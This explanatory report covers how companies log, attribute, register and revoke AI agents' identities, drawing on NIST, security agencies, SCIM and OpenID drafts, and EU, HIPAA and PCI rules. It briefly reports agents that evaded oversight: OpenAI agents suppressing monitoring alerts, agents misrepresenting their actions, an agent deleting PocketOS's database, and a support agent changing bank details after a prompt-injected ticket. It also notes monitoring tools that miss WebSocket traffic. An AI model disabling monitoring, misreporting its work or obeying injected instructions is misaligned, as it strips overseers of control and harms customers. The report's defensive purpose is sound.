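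The record would show only that the ticket could have caused the change. An investigator could test whether it did by repeating the task in a sandbox, with and without the ticket. One run of each would prove little, because the agent's actions vary between runs. But if the agent changed the bank details in 18 of 20 runs with the ticket and in none of 20 without it, the ticket would almost certainly be the cause.

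### An approval that nobody read

If Dana approves a change to the invoicing code and the log records `approved_by=dana`, the entry is good evidence that somebody using her account clicked the button. NIST warns that approvals no longer provide the intended accountability when people approve requests out of habit.

To judge the approval, an investigator needs to know exactly what change Dana's screen displayed, when it appeared, when she clicked, and how many other requests she had received. If she approved 40 changed lines after two seconds, and it was her sixtieth request that hour, she probably didn't read them, but the timing isn't proof because she might have reviewed the same lines earlier. Whoever designed a process with sixty approvals an hour shares the responsibility.

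SpruceID recommends that each request for more access make sense without the surrounding conversation. This would help both Dana, when she approves the request, and an auditor who reads it a year later. The OpenID Foundation prefers that people set rules in advance instead of constantly approving requests. The log should then record which version of a rule allowed the action and who set the rule.

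### Why two names don't prove intent

*Non-repudiation* means having evidence strong enough that someone can't credibly deny an action. It's impossible when the agent borrows Sam's credentials, because Sam can always say the agent did it. Giving the agent separate credentials helps. If it signs each request with its own private key, a valid signature shows that something with access to that key sent the request. Sam's name in the token shows that the company's authorization server allowed the agent to act for him within a certain scope.

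Neither fact shows that Sam wanted this particular action. As with entry C, the log would contain the same two names if the model had misunderstood him or followed malicious instructions in a ticket.

A signed record of the instruction is better evidence. South describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses two signed documents called mandates. An *intent mandate* records what the user asked for, such as a pair of running shoes for less than $100. When the agent finds a pair, the user signs a *cart mandate* for that purchase. If the two match, the user would have difficulty denying that they wanted the shoes.

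When the user has authorized a purchase in advance, the agent can generate the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions of the intent mandate. The evidence then shows only that the user set those conditions, since they may not have seen the shoes. Like PAuth, the method needs instructions that software can check. A signature on Sam's request to fix the invoice would prove that he wrote it, but not that he meant the agent to change how the company rounds tax for every customer.

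### Protecting the log

A log is useful evidence only if the people and programs it records can't quietly change it. SpruceID recommends append-only logs, in which software can add entries but not alter old ones, and cryptographic methods that reveal tampering. A common method is a hash chain. If *eᵢ* is the entry at position *i*, the system stores with it

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where H is a hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the value stored with the previous entry. If somebody changes entry 500 in a log of 10,000, the values for that entry and all later ones no longer match.

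An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate those 9,501 values. But if the company copies the latest value every hour to a separate system that the attacker can't change, the attacker can rewrite only the entries since the last copy without leaving evidence. The chain also doesn't make the entries true, so if the harness records the wrong clerk, the chain preserves that error.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to isolate agents so that they can't write to logs, and to require human approval for any request to delete records. The harness or a gateway should create the log entries. This precaution has become more important. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts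 and disable monitoring.

Missing log entries are harder to detect than altered ones. The OpenID Foundation found that some monitoring tools inspect ordinary web requests but not the traffic after a connection switches to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way communication. Actions missed this way would leave the hash chain intact, because they never entered it. Comparing the gateway's log with the database's could reveal them.

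### Inputs, versions and the agent's explanation

To repeat a run, an investigator needs a record of the names involved, the exact model version, Dana's standing instructions at the time, the available tools and everything the model read. South suggests adding the model, its provider and its version to the agent's identity token, which would give the receiving service some of this information. If the provider has since retired the model, the company can't repeat the run exactly, so the stored inputs and outputs may be the best evidence left.

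These records can become very large. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents' logs are often repetitive and contain much that is irrelevant to oversight. They are repetitive partly because the harness resends the whole history to the model at each step. If a task has 40 steps and each adds 1,250 tokens, saving the full history at every step would take 1,250 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,025,000 tokens. Saving each new piece once and referring to it afterwards would take about 50,000.

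Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their intent as well as their actions. For example, an agent could write, "I am opening this order to check the tax rate", before making the call. An investigator could then compare the statement with what the agent did next. The agencies recommend automatic checks for mismatches between an agent's stated intent and its actions.

But the model generates that statement like any other text, and it may not reflect what led to the call. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions. An explanation written after the event, like the one from the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, is even weaker evidence. The log should therefore label such statements as the agent's own and keep them separate from facts that other software recorded. Investigators can reasonably use the agent's statements to decide where to look first.

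### What attribution costs in privacy

A log with enough detail to answer all these questions also records when Sam works, which customers he deals with, what he asks and how quickly he approves things. His manager could use it to rank the clerks, though the company collected it to investigate security problems. South warns that the same traceability lets organizations follow users across services and build sensitive profiles of them.

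Customers also lose privacy, because the stored inputs include their tickets and orders. An attacker who breaks into the log may find more there than in any single database, possibly including a password pasted into a ticket.

Storing a hash instead of the text doesn't always keep the text secret. If order numbers have only six digits, a thief can hash all one million possibilities and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this unless the thief has the key, but investigators can't recover the original text from it either.

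The company can instead store identities separately from activity. Each log entry would contain a pseudonym for Sam, and a separate system that fewer people can access would hold the list of real names. The company could also delete the full inputs sooner than the record of who did what. Investigations would take longer, and an attack discovered after the company had deleted the inputs would be harder to explain.

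South also describes cryptographic methods that would let an agent prove a single fact, such as permission to read medical data, without revealing its identity. These methods are still hard to combine with existing identity standards and regulations.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations using these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise.

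None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade federation Leaseurope. The high-risk category probably includes an agent that ranks job applicants but not Dana's invoice agent.

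Article 12 also doesn't say which name to record. It specifically requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for certain systems that recognize people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other high-risk systems, it describes what the logs should make possible, such as finding risks and monitoring operation, but doesn't specify which fields to include.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires covered organizations to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient information. They must also give each user a unique name or number for tracking identity. If an agent works under a nurse's account, the identifier doesn't distinguish the nurse's actions from the agent's. Separate identifiers would solve this, but the rule doesn't specify how to record actions an agent takes for a nurse.

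For payment cards, the main rule is an industry standard, PCI DSS, which card companies enforce through contracts. It requires logs of each individual user's access to card data. Each entry must include the user's identity, the type of event, the time, whether the action succeeded, where it originated and what it affected. Organizations must keep the logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available for immediate analysis. The standard doesn't require a second identity, so a company could fill in every required field and still not know whether a person or an agent had opened a customer's card details.

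NIST's guidance is voluntary, but it could eventually matter as much as these rules. Wallsten and Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and they expect insurers and government buyers to adopt it too. A company that logs only the agent or only the human might then have to explain why.

Even a complete log entry may not name the party that gets sued. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that in November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over an attack by about 700 AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

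## Registering, reviewing and removing agent identities

A log entry that names `support-agent` helps an investigator only if they can look up what that agent is, who owns it and whether it should still be running. Companies keep such records for employees because payroll depends on them, but somebody has to create an agent's record deliberately and keep it accurate for as long as the agent exists.

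### Creating the record

Dana's company should register her support agent before giving it any access. The record needs a unique name, an owner, an end date and a purpose specific enough to check. A reviewer could object to payroll access if the stated purpose were "Answers clerks' questions about tickets and proposes corrections to the invoicing code", but "Improves customer support" would be too vague to support that objection.

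The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent to approved roles. Services should refuse any agent or key that the registry doesn't list. This would block a forgotten, unregistered prototype, but not a thief with a copy of a registered key, because the copy is identical to the original. Removing that key from the registry disables all its copies at once if every service checks the registry.

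The registry can't help if the agent uses Dana's credentials, because they belong to a current employee. Registration also has to be quick, because a developer who must wait two weeks for an account can copy a key in a minute. NIST makes the same point about consumer products, saying that people will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy.

SCIM, the protocol that many companies use to create and close employees' accounts, could carry agents' records too. Wahl, Zollner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)*, propose a schema for this. With it, the company could create matching records in every service the agent uses and add the agent to groups that have access rights. A simplified record might read:

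```
{
  "agentUserName": "support-agent",
  "displayName": "Customer support agent",
  "description": "Answers ticket questions, proposes invoice fixes",
  "active": true,
  "owners": [ { "value": "user-2819", "displayName": "Dana" } ]
}
```

The draft requires only `agentUserName`, `displayName` and `active`. An agent doesn't need an owner, and the draft's example, an agent for tour guides, has none. An owner can also be a group or another agent, so a company that wants a named person to be responsible for each agent has to add that rule itself.

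The schema is at an early stage. IETF's *SCIM Agentic Schema Draft Consolidation Progress* (2026) describes an effort in March to merge two competing drafts. One of them, Abbey and Cohen's *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (2025), expired in April. Wahl and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, Okta and Nextident, published theirs in June as an individual draft. It expires on 7 December 2026 unless they update or replace it.

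### Agents that exist for minutes

Suppose the support agent starts 20 helpers for each difficult ticket and handles 50 such tickets a day. Registering every helper would add 1,000 records a day, or 90,000 between quarterly reviews, and almost all the helpers would have finished long before their review. But without any record, an investigator who found a helper in a log would not know what it was for.

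The company can register the type of helper once and give each running copy a workload identity. The IETF slides describe how this could work with SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs. SCIM would provide "the right to an identity, not the identity itself". An administrator registers conditions, such as a particular software image on a particular platform, and the platform issues a credential only to a program that meets them. A reviewer then has one record to check and can still identify each copy in the logs.

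The slides leave open whether SCIM should also carry records of the copies. Their hypothetical example is a large public agent called Maudlin, whose provider wants customers to recognize it without learning about the provider's internal systems. A customer with a single record for Maudlin could block the whole agent, but would need the provider's help to find and stop one misbehaving copy.

### Access, reviews and changes

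*SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) proposes adding more detailed life-cycle information to the agent schema. A new agent would normally start as `established`, meaning it has a record but can't sign in, and become `active` once it passes the company's checks. The record can also have an end date, after which services should treat the agent as suspended and issue it no new tokens, even if nobody has updated the record.

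An end date reduces the risk from neglected agents, because an agent that nobody reviews eventually stops. An agent that is still needed may also stop if its owner misses a reminder, so the company should send warnings to more than one person.

At each review, a reviewer checks that the agent's purpose still exists, that its owner still works at the company and that the agent still needs its access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise comparing the registry with the agents that are running. If the registry lists 40 agents, a scan finds 43, and 36 appear in both, the company has seven unregistered agents to investigate and four records that may be out of date. An agent on Dana's account would appear in neither list, and a reviewer would find only Dana's access, all of which her job justifies.

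An agent can also change between reviews while its identity stays the same. Say the company approved the support agent in March, and in August Dana switches it to a cheaper model and adds a tool that sends email. The agent keeps the same name and key, so it still passes every identity check. But the new model may be more vulnerable to prompt injection, and data could also leak through the email tool.

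Neither SCIM draft has a field for the model or the tools. Otsuka and colleagues define an AI identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what people observe it doing. By that definition, Dana's changes made the March registration out of date, and she should have sought approval again. The six agencies recommend requiring agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. That could reveal a modified program, but might miss a change of model at an outside provider, because the program that calls the model could stay the same.

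With short-lived helpers, Dana only has to update one configuration, and every later copy will use it. The company needs to review the change before it takes effect, because a thousand helpers could run with it before the next day.

### Dana leaves the company

Dana's last day is a Friday. At 5 p.m. the personnel system closes her account, and what happens to her agent depends on how it signs in:

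| What the agent uses | After Dana's account closes | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own sign-in, with short-lived tokens | It stops when its current token expires, or sooner | Give the agent its own identity |
| An API key from Dana's repository account | It stops if the repository disables her keys with her account; otherwise it continues | Revoke the key at the repository |
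| A copied key for `support-test` | It continues | Find every program that uses the key, then replace it |
| Its own identity, with Dana as owner | It continues | Appoint a new owner |

If the agent used Dana's sign-in, closing her account prevents further misuse but leaves the weekend's tickets unsorted. On Monday somebody may be tempted to reopen her account or give the agent a colleague's key, and the agent would again be using a person's credentials.

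The copied `support-test` key is more dangerous, because nothing in Dana's personnel record refers to it. The agent keeps working, so nobody has a reason to look for the key. If Dana has a copy on her home computer, she can still use it. Replacing the key could stop other programs that depend on it, and the company may not discover which ones until they fail.

An agent with its own identity will work normally on Monday, but it will be orphaned, meaning that nobody is answerable for it. South advises companies not to tie the management of an agent too closely to one user, and to automate ownership transfers. The new owner should review the agent's purpose, access and schedule before accepting it, preferably while Dana is still there to answer questions. If nobody will take on the agent, the company should suspend it.

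Short-lived helpers don't solve this problem. Each one disappears by itself, but Dana's schedule will start new ones every night until somebody removes the schedule.

### Revoking a token and removing an identity

To stop an agent, a company needs to revoke its token, which cancels that credential, and remove its identity, which prevents it from getting another. Suppose the support agent received a one-hour token at 4:50 p.m., and the company wants to stop the agent at 5:00. If the company revokes only the token, the agent can request a new one at 5:01 because the authorization server still recognizes the agent. If the company removes only the identity, the agent can't get a new token, but a database that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the old one until 5:50.

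According to South, if a company revokes only a compromised agent's tokens, the agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, and so remain a dormant threat. The company should delete the identity centrally, tell every connected service to remove it from its access lists, and transfer or dispose of any data the agent held.

Under Kushwaha's proposal, a removed agent becomes `archived`, a permanent state in which it can't sign in, and services keep a read-only record that links its past actions to its identity. The ISO standard behind these states allows archived identities to return, but Kushwaha doesn't, because somebody could then quietly restore access that the company had withdrawn for cause. If the company needs the agent's function again, it should register a new agent.

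The two recommendations are mostly compatible. Dana's company can delete the agent's keys, permissions and accounts while keeping a record that gives no access. It also has to decide how long to keep that record, which data protection law may limit.

A company that suspects an attack shouldn't archive the agent immediately. Kushwaha proposes a `quarantined` state, which blocks all access, cancels the agent's tokens and freezes its record until an authorized reviewer releases it. An ordinary suspension doesn't freeze the record, so somebody could change the owner or the key details before investigators see them. The basic schema has only the `active` field, and the effect of setting it to `false` depends on the service. One service might end the agent's current session, while another only blocks the next sign-in.

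### Notifying other systems

Other services can't act on a removal until they learn of it. SCIM can be slow to notify them because, as Kushwaha notes, changes spread only as fast as systems poll for them. The Shared Signals Framework lets one system send security events to another almost immediately.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the framework in September 2025, along with two specifications that define particular events. Before then, services that relied on another company's sign-in system had no standard way to learn about changes after a user signed in, even though sessions often last days or weeks.

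*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines one set of events. It covers "human or robotic users", so it can apply to agents. When Dana's company removes the support agent, its identity provider could send the repository a `session-revoked` event, and the repository could end the agent's session at 5:00 instead of 5:50.

CAEP also has an event for changed or deleted credentials. The standard credential types include passwords, certificates and passkeys but not API keys, although two systems can agree to add a type. An old service that accepts only a static key may not receive events, in which case the company would have to revoke `support-test`'s key there by hand.

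All three specifications are final, but related work continues. OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that the working group decided in September to revise a profile for using CAEP across different products, then restart its review. *System for Cross-Domain Identity Management (SCIM) Profile for Security Event Tokens (SETs)*, by Hunt, Cam-Winget and colleagues, is now a proposed internet standard and defines similar messages for reporting changes to SCIM records.

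IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from February, is closer to Dana's case. It would let an identity provider tell an authorization server to cancel all of a user's tokens and issue no more until the user signs in again. An employee's departure is one of its examples. Cancelling the tokens would quickly stop an agent using Dana's OAuth tokens but not one using a copied API key. The draft was due to expire on 29 August.

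Because a revocation notice may arrive late, South suggests limiting how many operations a credential permits. If a credential is valid for 20 calls, a thief can make at most 20, however long the notice takes.

### What surveys say about current practice

Most organizations appear to have no formal process for registering, reviewing or removing agent identities. *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, reports that 78% "don't have documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities". The figure comes from an online survey of 383 IT and security professionals in August and September 2025. Oasis Security, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

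A company that reliably removes old agents but has no written policy would still count among the 78%. The announcement's subtitle makes a stronger claim, that these organizations "lack policies for creating AI identities". In other answers, only 14% of organizations reported that they had fully automated the creation and removal of AI identities, and 27% did it entirely by hand. More than 16% did not track when new AI identities were created. After a possible leak, 24% took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential.

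In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. The survey received 418 responses in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. The survey also found that 82% of enterprises had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year. The headline was that 82% "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but they may now know about the agents they discovered.

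In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident they could see their agents. If both percentages cover all the respondents, at least half were confident and had also found an agent they didn't know about. They seem overconfident, but companies that search carefully are also more likely to find forgotten agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* describes another survey from January 2026, which received 228 responses. Its sponsor, Aembit, also sells access controls for agents. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), which covers the same survey, reports that 67% of organizations used agents to automate tasks and that responsibility for agents' access was fragmented.

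All three sponsors benefit if the problem looks serious. Nothing suggests that these samples were random, so the 78% figure could be off by more than the roughly four percentage points expected for a random sample of 383. Still, two surveys with different questions and sponsors both found that only about a fifth of organizations had formal arrangements. The surveys are reasonable evidence that such arrangements are uncommon, but not of how many abandoned agents are running or how much harm they do.

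### Whether existing practice is a good foundation

NIST expects solutions for agents to build on established identity practice. Its best argument is that the common failures, including shared credentials, permanent keys and overly broad access, predate agents. Leaving an overly powerful token in a file, as happened at PocketOS, was bad practice before agents existed. Tools for issuing short-lived, narrow tokens already exist, and a company that can't keep track of its service accounts is unlikely to do better with a completely new system.

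The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organizations to manage AI security within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. They concede that governance designed for people "does not always translate" well to autonomous agents.

Several commenters on NIST's post object that permission at the start of a task is not enough, because an agent can later change tools, delegate work or find another route to its goal. One points out that even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid, a company can lose track of whether the agent is acting within the authority it originally received. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies proposes checking each consequential action against recognized authority before it happens, and blocking it if that authority can't be established.

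The support agent example shows why this objection is strong. The agent had permission to change the customer's bank details, even though a hostile ticket prompted it to do so. Defenders of existing practice can reply that the six agencies already recommend checking authorization on every request, and that NIST points to newer standards for describing permissions in more detail. But checking the same permission more often doesn't reveal whether Sam wanted the change, and a new identity system would have the same problem.

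Companies also have to decide whether to trust each other's agents. A commenter from Hushmesh, which is developing its own approach to this, argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organization that runs it, including its staff, key management and infrastructure. Suppose Dana's agent asks a supplier's agent to arrange a delivery, and that agent contacts one at a shipping company. The shipping company depends on how well the other two companies manage their agents. If each had an independent 5% chance of a serious lapse, the chance of at least one lapse would be almost 10%, and it would grow with every company added. Hushmesh wants cryptographic links between agents, people, organizations and authority, so that outsiders can verify more of these dependencies.

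Otsuka and colleagues want agent identity to be designed from first principles. They argue that agents, unlike people, have no body, no continuous memory and no legal standing, and that the same agent can behave differently when given the same input. This is a good argument against treating agents as employees, but a weaker one against existing practice for software, because Dana's nightly script has no body or legal standing either, and the company still gave it an account. The important difference is that the agent behaves unpredictably. Otsuka and colleagues do rate SPIFFE and related workload standards as ready for production, though only for establishing identity.

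South takes a position between the two, arguing that existing standards work well when a user is present and the agent stays within one organization's systems, but may fall short when agents work unattended or across organizations. So the sensible first step for Dana's company is to apply the old rules properly. They would give her agent an owner and let the company switch it off, but a supplier couldn't use them to decide whether to trust it.

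### Official recommendations and NIST's project

Besides a registry, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents and services authenticate each other on every call, and that agents provide fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged action. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. Agents must not change their own permissions, and any delegation they start without approval needs an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. The organization should also specify in its policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk.

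These recommendations are demanding, and many older services can't support them. A company with limited time would probably gain most from the registry and from removing unused keys, because neither requires it to rebuild its agents.

The agencies also refer organizations to the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) for help assessing threats before deployment. OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models and another for agentic applications. The agencies warn that the first list concentrates on weaknesses in models and may miss attacks unique to agents. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the agentic list gives mitigation advice for each risk but doesn't define an identity protocol or specify authorization controls that developers could implement directly. Dana could use the agentic list to check whether her plan misses a risk, but she would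 need other standards to build the registration and removal process.

NIST's project is meant to supply practical examples. NIST plans to publish more blog posts, an online resource hub and formal guidance. Its next post will cover principles for designing agents' identity and authorization. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, but the project had not reached the demonstration stage by late 2026. The announcement of Galluzzo's talk on 10 November, nine months after the paper, still described the demonstration project as "planned".
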